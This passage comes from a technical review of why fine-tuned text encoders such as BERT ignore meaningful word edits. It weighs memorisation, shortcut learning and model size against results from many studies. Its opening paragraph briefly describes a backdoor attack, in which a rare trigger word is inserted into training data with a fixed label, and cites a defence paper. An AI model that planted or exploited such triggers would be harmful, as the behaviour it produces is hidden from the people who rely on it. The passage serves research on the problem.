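There is good evidence that a fragment of a text can determine a model's answer if it recurs in the training data. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word, to some of the training texts and gives them all the same chosen label. The trained model then tends to give that label whenever the trigger appears, almost regardless of the other words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, treat such backdoors as the memorisation of an element of a text, which can be a word, a phrase, a structure or a style. They found that memorisation is stronger when the element occurs more often in the training data. This supports the explanation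 based on memorised correlations, but it doesn't show that a fragment from a single ordinary example would have the same effect.

### Stored exceptions that protect a shortcut

Memorised examples could also have an indirect effect, by letting a model keep a shortcut that it would otherwise have to improve on. For example, when the premise is about two women dancing, the invented NLI classifier with a large weight for "nobody" gives "Nobody is swimming" a 98.8% probability of contradiction, although the correct label is neutral. Neutral gets about 0.7%, so if this pair were in the training data, the gradient for the weight linking "swimming" to neutral would be 0.007 − 1 = −0.993, which would push the model strongly towards using the verb.

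Now suppose a larger network memorises this pair and raises the probability of the correct label, neutral, to 99%. The gradient shrinks to −0.01, so the pair has almost no further effect on how the network treats verbs. The network still answers contradiction for new pairs in which "nobody" occurs with an unrelated verb. The undersensitivity then appears mainly on texts the network hasn't memorised, so a test that edits only the memorised exceptions could miss it.

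Researchers disagree about whether memorisation generally harms performance on new data. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) lists *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), by Bayat and colleagues, among several papers that link memorisation to worse generalisation, but also cites a finding that memorising wrong labels did not harm factual reasoning.

Feldman's theory is that memorisation often helps. Many datasets have a long tail of rare cases, and a model that has only one example of a rare case may have to store it to get similar cases right. It can't easily distinguish a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, so it stores both. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites experiments on images and text that support Feldman's theory, but cautions that the theory's assumptions may not hold for more typical datasets.

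A model that learns from the keyboard pair that "piano" and "keyboard" can refer to the same instrument gets better at comparing words. Storing exceptions can therefore either teach a model about word meanings or make learning them unnecessary.

### What encoders memorise, and when

Zheng and Jiang tested the long-tail theory on DistilBERT with sentiment, NLI and topic classification. To avoid retraining, they estimated how much the probability of an example's label would fall if that example counted slightly less in training:

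M(z) = −∇P(y | x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the example with text x and label y, L is its loss, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. Because the calculation takes a lot of computation, they fine-tuned only the last two of DistilBERT's six layers and the output layer.

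The most strongly memorised examples were unusual ones. In SST-2, positive phrases made up 23.2% of the phrases in an average negative review, 35.8% in the most memorised tenth of negative reviews, and 14.9% in the least memorised tenth. Memorised positive reviews contained fewer positive phrases than usual. In SNLI, "keyboard" and "piano" occurred together in only two training pairs. Many examples had a memorisation score of zero, including a pair in which a baseball player hits a home run and the hypothesis is that "the cat eats sheep".

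Memorised examples also helped the model classify new texts. Removing the 30% of SST-2 training examples with the highest memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. This fits the long-tail theory, although both effects are small.

Zheng and Jiang then divided each example's score among its words, using a version of integrated gradients. In SST-2, the words with the highest values tended to count against the label. One negative review praises a film's "tremendous promise" before complaining about its clichés. DistilBERT had to memorise the praise, probably because the complaint already points to the right label.

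To check the method, they masked the top-ranked words in a training example z, giving z′, and measured how much less the example then helped the model with its original version:

Reduction rate = (I(z, z) − I(z′, z)) / I(z, z)

I(z′, z) measures how much training on z′ influences the model's output for z. Masking the top-ranked words reduced this influence much more than masking random words did, until nearly 90% of the words were masked. The model's memory of an example therefore seems to depend more on some words than on others, as the fragment explanation requires. But the test changes the training text, so it doesn't show whether those words alone would make the model recall the label when they appear in a new text.

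These findings may answer one objection to the memorisation account, which is that GradObstinate replaces the word that contributes most to the output, and that word would be expected to belong to the stored fragment. If the fragment instead consists of words that normally count against the label, GradObstinate will often leave it intact. In the review about clichés, it might replace "cliches" and leave "tremendous promise" in place. A decisive test would turn the complaint into praise and check whether DistilBERT still output "negative", but Zheng and Jiang didn't try such edits. They also found the word scores for NLI too hard to interpret, so the pattern may not hold there.

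Whether an encoder memorises wrong labels also depends on how long it trains. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) fine-tuned BERT to label names in news text as people, places and so on, after randomly changing up to half of the training labels. In the first epochs (passes through the training data), BERT learned the general patterns. Its performance then levelled off for several epochs, during which it gave the correct labels even where the training labels were wrong. It began to memorise the errors only after that. With 30% of the labels changed, its score on new text during the level period was only 0.9% lower than with clean data.

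RoBERTa and DeBERTa went through the same phases, but a BERT without pretraining showed no such pause. After four epochs, Tänzer and colleagues could identify most of the mislabelled examples from their losses alone.

In the same study, BERT needed at least 25 examples of a rare type of name before it began to predict the type at all, and about 100 before its performance levelled off. On a biomedical dataset, the minimum was nearly 50. If other tasks are similar, a fragment from one training example is unlikely to determine the output on many new texts. Most of the learning also takes place before the encoder begins to store exceptions, which weakens the idea that stored exceptions stop it from learning about other words.

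However, random errors may be unusually hard to memorise. *NoiseBench* (2024) used the same kind of task to compare simulated errors with real ones, including those made by crowd workers and language models. Models memorised the simulated errors after the same delay, but memorised the real ones immediately. This is probably because real errors follow patterns. If crowd workers keep making the same mistake, a model can learn it as a correlation without storing any single example.

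Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, looked for where models store such labels. They fine-tuned BERT and three GPT-style models of similar size on 12 classification tasks, including SST-2, MRPC and RTE, with 15% of the training labels wrong. After 50 epochs, they replaced some of each model's 12 layers with the corresponding layers from a model trained on the correct labels. If one layer stored the wrong labels, replacing it should have removed them.

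For most combinations of model and task, replacing any single layer made the model lose less than 15% of the memorised labels. In one of the GPT-style models, removing the memories completely required replacing 7 to 10 layers on RTE and SST-2. The early layers mattered most for RTE, while the first and middle layers mattered most for SST-2. Across the tasks, deeper layers mattered more when the model did better on new data. Dankers and Titov conclude that the layers gradually move a mislabelled example towards its assigned label.

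Feldman and Zhang reached a compatible result with images. When they retrained only the last layer on different samples, their method completely failed to detect memorised examples. Memorised labels therefore seem to affect the vectors that reach the output layer, rather than only the output layer itself. Because the labels are stored across so many layers, it is hard to predict how much of a text must stay unchanged for the model to retrieve its label.

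### Training texts compared with unseen ones

Wang, Shi and Zhang ran the GradObstinate search on both training and held-out texts. Held-out texts have no stored labels of their own, so if stored examples were the main cause of undersensitivity, the search should succeed much more often on training texts. The table gives its success rates on both, in per cent, for different numbers of replaced words. It uses the appendix's dataset labels, which conflict with the main results for MRPC and SST-2.

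| Dataset | 1 word | 5 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.08 / 94.51 | 81.63 / 82.05 | 59.47 / 59.30 |
| MRPC | 99.51 / 97.73 | 97.57 / 95.48 | 89.72 / 87.88 |
| SST-2 | 96.60 / 95.77 | 97.67 / 93.52 | 97.99 / 93.35 |
| SQuAD | 91.86 / 89.32 | 69.70 / 67.20 | 23.40 / 18.30 |

With one word replaced, the success rates on training texts and unseen texts differ by at most about 2.5 points. On SNLI they are 95.08% and 94.51%, so whatever produces the successes on unseen texts can presumably produce nearly all of those on training texts. Memorisation could still help with an unseen text that resembles a stored one, but in Feldman and Zhang's experiment only about 3% of ImageNet's test images were substantially influenced by a single memorised image.

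The one-word comparison isn't very sensitive, because the search makes up to ten tries and nearly always succeeds. Suppose a single try worked 50% of the time on training texts and 40% on unseen ones, and the tries were independent. The success rates within ten tries would then be 99.9% and 99.4%, so the ten-point difference would shrink to half a point.

The results for replacing more words largely avoid this problem. With five SNLI words replaced, the success rate is far enough below 100% to reveal a difference between training texts and unseen ones, and most hypotheses still have some of their original words. Yet the rate is slightly higher on unseen texts, and that difference could easily be chance. The premise also remains intact, but it would be little help in retrieving a label because SNLI uses the same premise with hypotheses that have different labels.

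On SST-2, success on training texts rises from 96.60% to 97.99% as the number of replaced words increases from one to ten, while success on held-out texts falls from 95.77% to 93.35%. Wang, Shi and Zhang suggest that this may be because the task is sentence classification and the models are memorising all the training data.

A gap between training and held-out texts fits memorisation, but the rise on training texts as more words are replaced doesn't. Replacing more words leaves less of the stored text, which should make the label harder to retrieve. The rise more likely occurs because the search chooses the new words. Each extra replacement is another chance to insert a word that favours the original label, and SST-2 has only two labels.

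Text length may explain part of the gap. This version of SST-2 has 67,349 training texts, many of them short phrases cut from reviews, while the 1,821 test texts are whole sentences. Zheng and Jiang used only 6,920 training texts from the same source. Ten replacements can change every word of a short phrase, so the search can choose the entire text. Text length doesn't explain why success on the test sentences falls, so memorisation may still have some effect.

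The SQuAD results may be better evidence for memorisation, although Wang, Shi and Zhang don't interpret them this way. The gap is 2.5 points with one word replaced, reaches 7.8 with nine, and is 5.1 with ten. The passage stays the same, so a model could have learned to associate a training passage with particular answers. In one training example, the search replaced every word of "Who inspired this hiatus?", a question about Beyoncé's career break, and RoBERTa still answered "her mother".

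But the search also managed this with some passages RoBERTa had not trained on, including one for a question about which radio network carried the Super Bowl. The figures for five or more words come from only the first 1,000 questions in each set. Those questions cover few articles, so a difference in subject could also produce a gap of this size.

The largest gap between training and test texts in the one-word results comes from the antonym baseline, which does no search. On SNLI, it succeeded on 32.26% of training texts but only 24.13% of test texts. An eight-point difference between two sets of about 10,000 texts is far too large to be chance, and Wang, Shi and Zhang don't discuss it. Memorisation might be the reason, but texts whose target word had no antonym seem to have counted as failures, so the training texts may have contained more words that the method could replace. Comparing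 the two sets only on words with antonyms would separate these possibilities.

The effect of duplicates is even less clear, because the GradObstinate experiments didn't record how often each text or phrase occurred in the training data. The transfer results don't fit the idea of stored examples well either. Replacements found for ALBERT on news paraphrases often left DistilBERT's output on SNLI unchanged, although the two models had been fine-tuned on different data. But few of Welbl and colleagues' edits carried over from RoBERTa to a BERT model fine-tuned on the same data.

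An earlier version of the GradObstinate paper, titled *Investigating the Existence of "Secret Language" in Language Models*, gave more attention to memorisation. Its July 2023 abstract mentioned a discussion of the effect's causes and its "potential connection to memorization". The revised abstract, from August 2023, mentions neither, and the revised paper keeps only the remark about SST-2. For SNLI, it suggests that the training and test texts are of the same kind, or that the model relies on heuristics that work for common types of example, which is essentially the shortcut explanation.

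### Facts from pretraining

A model can also answer a question without using the passage if it learned the answer in pretraining. Wang, Shi and Zhang replaced "sculpted" with "volunteered" in a question about who sculpted Chopin's tombstone, and RoBERTa still answered Clésinger. It could have learned this in pretraining, but the passage also describes the tombstone, so we can't tell from this example where the answer came from.

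This explanation applies mainly to questions about the real world. The model has no fact to recall when it judges an SNLI pair about an unnamed man playing a keyboard, or the sentiment of most film reviews. Even in question answering the explanation is limited, because an encoder trained on SQuAD can only select words from the passage. If an experimenter replaces the correct name everywhere in the passage, the encoder can't output the old name even if it has memorised it, though a model that writes its own answers can.

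Wang, Shi and Zhang tried a few of their replacements on GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which are much larger models of this second type, without giving them a passage. When they replaced "amazon forest" with nonsense in a question about how people cleared forest there for crops, both models still answered "slash and burn". When they replaced "Gaussian integer expression" with nonsense in a question about what a and b represent in such an expression, GPT-3 changed its answer and ChatGPT did not understand the question. The researchers suspect the models are biased towards popular concepts.

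The models had no passage to read, so their answers must have come from what they had learned in training, and part of a question was evidently enough to retrieve some of them. This is the fragment mechanism applied to facts. It is less clear whether this is a mistake, because the rest of the question was still about how people cleared forest for crops, and "slash and burn" is a reasonable answer to that even when the Amazon isn't mentioned.

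Yes/no questions are a better way to test encoders for facts memorised in pretraining, because an encoder can still answer "yes" from memory after the passage has changed. Chaturvedi and colleagues' hand-edited passages allow a rough comparison between HotpotQA and CoQA. HotpotQA's passages come from Wikipedia, which was part of the pretraining text of both BERT and RoBERTa, and all of the edits to them changed entities. CoQA's stories contain many events that a model is less likely to have memorised as facts. If memorised facts were a major cause, the edits should have hurt performance more on HotpotQA than on CoQA.

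The larger BERT's accuracy fell by 32.1 points on HotpotQA and 19.6 on CoQA, as this explanation predicts. The larger RoBERTa lost almost the same on both, 22.6 and 21.5 points, although it had much more pretraining text from which to learn facts. BERT also gave one answer to most of the HotpotQA questions, both original and edited, so it may have favoured that answer whatever the passage contained. The two datasets were also edited in different ways, so even BERT's result is weak evidence that it relied on remembered facts.

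Researchers also disagree about where encoders store such facts. Dankers and Titov cite one study that found neurons associated with facts mostly in BERT's top layers, and another that found BERT retrieved facts in its early layers, while later layers only raised the probability of the answer. They also cite evidence that researchers can edit a fact in layers other than those where their methods locate it, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the fact.

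## Over-parameterisation and model size

Encoders need spare capacity to memorise exceptions, and they have plenty. The smaller BERT has 110 million parameters, or about 280 for each of the 393,000 training pairs in MNLI. A network is over-parameterised if it has enough parameters to fit every training label, even if the labels are random.

Over-parameterisation might cause undersensitivity in two ways. First, spare capacity may let a network keep a shortcut and memorise the examples that contradict it, so training never forces it to use the other words. Theory and experiments on images give this explanation some support, but larger pretrained encoders generally rely on shortcuts less than smaller ones. Second, a large network's output may not depend on most dimensions of its vectors, so a new word can change the vector without changing the label. Such dimensions certainly exist, but small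 networks and perfect classifiers have them too.

### The cheapest way to fit every label

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain how a large network can come to rely on a shortcut even when better evidence is available. They compare how large the network's weights must be if it relies on the shortcut and if it relies on the better evidence.

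An invented version of NLI has 100 training pairs and two labels, contradiction (+1) and no contradiction (−1). The shortcut feature is +1 if the hypothesis contains a negative word and −1 otherwise. It matches the label in 90 pairs, and the other 10 are exceptions. The core feature is the result of comparing the two sentences, which is the actual task. The network makes this comparison imperfectly, so the core feature matches the label in only 80 pairs, 72 of the 90 that the shortcut gets right and 8 of the 10 exceptions.

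A large network also has a private feature for each training pair, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for every other text. A weight on this feature changes the score of one training pair and nothing else, so it works as a simple form of memorisation. The score is

score = s · shortcut + c · core + private weight

The network outputs "contradiction" if the score is positive. To fit every label with a safe margin, it must give contradictions a score of at least 1 and all other examples a score of at most −1.

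Many sets of weights do this. If gradient descent runs long enough on a linear classifier that can fit every label, it moves towards the set with the smallest norm, which means the smallest sum of squared weights. Three simple solutions have these sums:

- **Shortcut only (s = 1).** Each of the 10 exceptions starts with a score of 1 in the wrong direction and needs a private weight of size 2 to correct it. The sum is 1² + 10 × 2² = 41.
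- **Core feature only (c = 1).** The comparison is wrong for 20 pairs, so the sum is 1² + 20 × 2² = 81.
- **Memorisation only.** All 100 pairs need a private weight of size 1, so the sum is 100.

Using the shortcut alone gives a smaller sum than using the core feature alone because it leaves fewer pairs to memorise. The best solution uses both features, with s = 0.66 and c = 0.28, and reduces the sum to about 30.

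In this network, a new contradiction that contains a negative word scores 0.66 + 0.28 = 0.94. Replacing the verb so that the sentences no longer conflict changes the core feature to −1, and the score falls to 0.66 − 0.28 = 0.38. The network still outputs contradiction, although it fits every training label.

A small network without private features makes the same mistake after ordinary training, as the table below shows. In reweighted training, each exception counts nine times, so the exceptions count as much in total as the other pairs. In the last row, the training set contains only 10 pairs of each kind, and the core feature matches the label in 8 of each 10. The two networks' weights are on different scales, so only the signs of their final scores can be compared.

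| Network | Training | s | c | Score after the edit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.81 | Wrong |
| Small | Reweighted | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 | Right |
| Large | Ordinary or reweighted | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.38 | Wrong |
| Large | 10 pairs of each kind | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 | Right |

Reweighting helps the small network because that network can't fit every pair and has to compromise between them. The large network can fit them all whatever their weights in the loss, so reweighting doesn't change where training ends. In this example, spare capacity stops one of the remedies from working but doesn't create the reliance on the shortcut.

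Sagawa and colleagues prove a more general version, using many random noise features instead of private ones. With enough of them, the noise in one example barely overlaps with the noise in any other, so the network can use it to memorise. If n is the number of training examples and n_min the number of exceptions, then

‖w_shortcut‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min / σ²

‖w_core‖² ≥ γ₃ · n / σ²

where σ² sets the size of the noise and the γs are constants. The cost of using the shortcut grows with the number of exceptions, while the cost of using the core feature grows with the whole dataset. Under the theorem's conditions, which include at most one exception in 2,001 examples, a large enough network gets at least two-thirds of some group of examples wrong.

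The argument depends on the core feature being noisier than the shortcut. If comparing the sentences gave the right label for all 100 pairs, the core feature alone could fit them with a weight norm of 1, and the solution with the smallest norm would rely on it almost entirely. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the core feature may not be noisier in practice, but suggest that a large network could also neglect an accurate core feature if using it required a complicated function with large weights. This second case seems closer to NLI, where comparing two sentences is much more complicated than detecting a negative word.

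### Experiments on images

Sagawa and colleagues ran all their experiments on two image datasets and one set of artificial numerical data, not on text. In CelebA, the label is whether a person has blond hair and the shortcut is the person's gender. In Waterbirds, the label is whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird and the shortcut is the background. They grouped the test examples by label and shortcut, then recorded the highest error rate of any group.

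For CelebA, they varied the width of an image network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on 1 to 10,000 random features computed from a pretrained network's output. The table gives worst-group error as a percentage.

| Dataset | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, over-parameterised models | Ordinary training, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | Over 60 at the largest widths | Over 50 |
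| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 at best | About 44 |
| Artificial data | 28.5 | About 55 | Over 48 |

Increasing model size raised worst-group error only with reweighted training. With ordinary training, the error was high at every size, as in the invented example. Standard fine-tuning of an encoder doesn't reweight exceptions, so the last column is more relevant to undersensitivity, and it gives little reason to think size is the cause.

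In the artificial data, the harm from size disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise, and also when they made exceptions half of the data. Large networks could also learn the core feature from balanced data. When the researchers kept only 3.4% of CelebA's training images to make the groups equal, a large network's worst-group error was 15.1%, lower than any reweighted model's. But its average error was 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for ordinary training on all the images.

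That drop in average accuracy fits a later theoretical result about ordinary training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a shortcut and its loss on test data of the same kind as the training data. A model of any size can therefore do best on such data by using the shortcut.

### What larger encoders learn from exceptions

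*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) covers text as well as images. It groups MNLI pairs by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The rarest group in training was entailments with one of these words, at 1,483 of 205,357 pairs (0.7%). These entailments correspond to the ten exceptions in the invented example.

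BERT models of different widths and depths were fine-tuned for 20 epochs, with the aim of reaching a training accuracy close to 100%. Among pretrained models, error on the worst group fell as width or depth increased, but among models that started from random parameters, size made almost no difference. The result for pretrained models is evidence against the idea that larger models simply memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut, because the extra capacity should then not have helped with new exceptions. Part of the improvement may just be that larger pretrained models are better at NLI in general.

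Ordinary training still left accuracy low on the worst MNLI group. Pham and colleagues report 67.5%, compared with 77.7% in an earlier study that trained its model specifically to reduce the highest group loss. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also finds that larger models generally do better on the worst group if they have suitable pretraining and the training method balances the labels. It adds that over-parameterisation can sometimes do harm, so the benefit of size depends partly on how the model is trained.

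Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, examined how encoders learn from exceptions. They fine-tuned encoders on MNLI and tested them on HANS, then fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs and tested on PAWS-QQP. Word overlap is a misleading cue in both tests. The table gives average accuracy (%) over five runs.

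| Encoder | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| Smaller BERT | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| Larger BERT | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

The larger BERT scored about nine points more than the smaller one on HANS. MNLI contains 727 pairs like those in HANS, in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label isn't entailment. To test whether encoders learned from such pairs, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those whose sentences overlapped most. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained encoders did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect.

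These encoders were evidently not just memorising the exceptions. Memorising a training pair would have helped with that pair only, but training on the exceptions improved accuracy on new sentences. The smaller BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, while the training loss on the exceptions was still falling. If BERT had been reducing that loss by memorisation alone, HANS accuracy should not have risen.

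PAWS-QQP is stronger evidence for the memorisation claim. Quora Question Pairs contains 247 similar exceptions, yet every encoder scored below 50% on PAWS-QQP, and size made little difference. Tu and colleagues think encoders need more examples to learn these sentences. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS-QQP sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex grammar. Encoders trained directly on examples from each test quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but only around 90% on PAWS-QQP, even with 11,990 training examples.

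### Smaller, pruned and distilled encoders

If spare capacity were the main reason that encoders keep shortcuts, smaller encoders, which have less of it, should rely on shortcuts less. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned models with between 4.4 million and 355 million parameters on MNLI and measured their average accuracy on HANS, where chance is 50%.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | HANS |
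|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 76.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| Smaller BERT (base) | 110 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| Larger BERT | 340 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| Smaller ALBERT | 11 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| Larger ALBERT | 17 | 85.5 | 70.5 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 125 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 355 | 90.0 | 82.1 |

The four smallest BERTs did hardly better than chance on HANS, although MNLI accuracy rose by more than 12 points from the tiny version to the medium one. Only the two full-sized BERTs improved substantially. However, the smaller ALBERT, with 11 million parameters, matches a BERT with 110 million. ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, so it does far more computation than its parameter count suggests. The number of parameters therefore doesn't predict reliance on this shortcut very well.

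The training software mattered about as much as model size. The smaller BERT scored 69.0% on HANS with Bhargava and colleagues' own training program but averaged only 54.0% with a standard one, although its MNLI accuracy was almost identical. The larger BERT did better than the smaller one with both programs, but comparing sizes across different studies would be nearly worthless.

They also limited how much of each encoder could change during fine-tuning by using adapters, which are small trainable modules inside each layer, and keeping the pretrained parameters fixed. With adapters and the standard program, HANS accuracy was 57.2% for the larger BERT and 75.9% for the larger RoBERTa, compared with 72.0% and 80.0% when all the parameters could change. Each adapter result comes from a single run, but if the memorisation claim were right, accuracy should have been higher with adapters.

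Selecting training data had some of the effect that Sagawa and colleagues found with images. The larger RoBERTa did well on both MNLI and HANS after training on about a quarter of MNLI, made up mostly of pairs that were hard for RoBERTa. Adding another 13% of the data eliminated the improvement on HANS. Bhargava and colleagues couldn't find a similar subset for the smaller BERT.

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) reduced the smaller, 12-layer BERT in several ways. Pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Distillation, which produced DistilBERT and MiniLM, trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. For comparison, they also tested a BERT cut to its first six layers and a six-layer BERT with its own pretraining. FEVER is a dataset for checking factual claims, and its symmetric test set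 exposes models that rely on cues in the claim. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109 | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 87.2 | 84.4 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 |
| 40% pruned | 65.4 | 84.0 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 57.2 |
| 60% pruned | 43.6 | 83.4 | 52.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 |
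| 70% pruned | 32.7 | 81.8 | 52.2 | 85.9 | 56.6 |
| DistilBERT | 66 | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 |
| MiniLM | 66 | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 |
| First six layers | 66 | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 |
| Six layers, own pretraining | 66 | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 |

Pruning a fifth of the weights left MNLI accuracy intact but lowered HANS accuracy by more than four points. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, the units that carry out self-attention, had much the same effect. Pruning also lowered accuracy most on MNLI pairs without an obvious cue. The accuracy gap between "easy" pairs, whose labels a hypothesis-only classifier can predict, and "hard" ones grew from 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed to 22.7 points with 85% removed.

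The two six-layer models without distillation scored within about a point of DistilBERT and MiniLM on HANS. Losing half the layers therefore seems to be the larger part of the problem, although Du and colleagues think distillation itself makes models less robust. But lost capacity can't be the whole explanation. When Du and colleagues trained a 40%-pruned BERT to copy the full model's probabilities, adjusted to be less confident on easy examples, its HANS score rose from 54.7% to 58.6%, close to the full model's 59.8%.

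GradObstinate's success rate on SNLI might therefore have been lower with a full-sized encoder than it was with DistilBERT.

The memorisation claim could still be defended against all these studies on the grounds that most of them compare networks that are all very large for their data. Even a BERT with 70% of its weights pruned has about 83 parameters per MNLI training pair. The theory by Sagawa and colleagues is mainly about what changes when a network becomes able to fit every label. Pretrained encoders too small to do so would be a fairer test, but they would also tend to be much less accurate.

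HANS and PAWS-QQP also depend mostly on word order, so they provide little evidence about replaced words. The evidence on single words is more limited and more mixed. The larger BERT did far better than the smaller one on Chaturvedi and colleagues' first set of colour questions, but only slightly better on NLI pairs that differ by one word. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment with random tokens, the larger RoBERTa kept its MNLI label more often than the smaller BERT, but most of those texts had no correct label.

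Greater size also doesn't reliably help generative models that are much larger than encoders. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives results for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters after further training on data with misleading cues. On one instruction-following task with a cue rate of 90%, the accuracies after supervised training were 33.8%, 33.4% and 31.4%, in order of increasing model size. After training on preferences between answers, they were 35.8%, 37.2% and 38.2%. The comparison with encoders is loose because the task isn't classification.

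### The dimensions that the output ignores

The claim about ignored dimensions follows from the output layer. With three labels, the score of label k is z_k = w_k · C, where C is the pooled vector of 768 numbers in the smaller BERT. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z₁) gives

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(z₂ − z₁) + exp(z₃ − z₁))

The other two probabilities depend on the same two differences, z₂ − z₁ and z₃ − z₁. Adding 5 to every score, for instance, changes nothing. If a new word changes the pooled vector from C to C + d, all three probabilities stay exactly the same when

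(w₂ − w₁) · d = 0 and (w₃ − w₁) · d = 0

These are two linear equations in 768 unknowns, so their solutions form a space of at least 766 dimensions. A change of any size within that space has no effect on the output. With two labels, the space has at least 767 dimensions. In general, for a linear output layer with D inputs and K labels, it has at least D − (K − 1) dimensions.

The formula contains the length of the vector and the number of labels, but not the number of parameters or training examples. BERT-tiny's vectors have 128 dimensions, and its output is unaffected by at least 126 of them, or 98.4%, compared with 99.7% for the smaller BERT. A plain linear classifier with 768 inputs and three labels has only 2,304 weights, so it would not be over-parameterised if it had a million training examples, but its output would still be unaffected by 766 dimensions.

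A perfect NLI classifier with the same output layer would ignore them as well. Its three probabilities add up to one, so only two can vary independently, and two dimensions are enough to determine the output. A change that should alter the label can do so only if it falls within those two dimensions.

Model size would matter if word replacements moved the pooled vector in random directions. On average, 2/768 (0.26%) of the squared length of each change would then lie in the two dimensions that affect the output, compared with 2/128 (1.6%) for BERT-tiny. A change of the same length would therefore have less effect in the larger model.

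But fine-tuning adjusts every layer to reduce the loss, so the directions aren't random. If a word helps predict the training labels, the gradient pushes its effect towards the two dimensions the output uses. The network can also make up for a small change with larger output weights. Welbl and colleagues' data augmentation, for example, made BERT much less vulnerable to name swaps without changing the length of its vectors.

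The calculation can't show how often an encoder represents a word replacement without changing its answer. Researchers can investigate this by, for example, retraining the output layer on the same vectors.

### Invariances that small and large encoders share

Even if larger encoders rely on shortcuts less, they might ignore the same edits as smaller ones. Rawal and Toneva (2024), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, tested this with five BERT models, from the tiny version to the smaller of the two standard ones. They fine-tuned each on SST-2. For each text x, a search looked for an edited version x′ that changed one model's probabilities as little as possible, by minimising

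‖m(x) − m(x′)‖₁

where m(x) is the model's list of probabilities. They then gave the same edit to another model and checked whether its label stayed the same. A second, stricter score also took account of how similarly the edit changed the two models' probabilities.

The larger models usually kept their labels on edits found for models of any size. The smaller models were less likely to keep theirs on edits found for the larger ones. The pattern was similar on a dataset of news topics. Rawal and Toneva also used generative models as sentiment classifiers on 100 texts from SST-2. In OpenAI's InstructGPT family, which ranged from roughly 350 million to 175 billion parameters, the larger models kept their labels more often than the smaller ones on edits found for GPT-2.

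This is weak evidence that undersensitivity grows with size, because most of the edits were synonyms or spelling mistakes, such as "loud" becoming "luod". A good sentiment classifier should keep its label after either. The edit closest to replacing a word with one of different meaning was swapping one social group for another, as when "Men love sports" becomes "Women love sports". Larger models shared more invariances on these swaps too, but such a swap shouldn't normally change the sentiment.

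The simpler of the two scores can also be misleading. A BERT with random parameters except for a trained output layer labelled every text positive and was right about half the time. Because it never changed its label, it got a perfect score for sharing the fully pretrained model's invariances. The stricter score was much lower at that stage and rose gradually during pretraining.

Repeating the experiment with antonyms, and having people check the new labels, would show whether larger encoders also share the harmful invariances of smaller ones. Rawal and Toneva's method would need little change because it already separates the choice of permitted replacements from the search.

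## Pretraining and robustness training as causes

Encoders of different sizes may share invariances because they share a pretraining method. BERT's pretraining deliberately puts some wrong words in the text, and the model has to make good predictions despite them. Some researchers also use robustness training, which teaches a model to keep its output when words are replaced by supposed synonyms. Both pretraining and robustness training might teach an encoder to discount single words.

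The evidence on robustness training is more direct, because experimenters have trained the same encoders with and without it. But robustness training can't be the original cause, since ordinary fine-tuned encoders never go through it. Pretraining affects every encoder, but its random word replacements mostly train a model to ignore words that don't fit their sentence, and do much less to make it ignore an antonym or a plausible name.

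### Random words in the pretraining text

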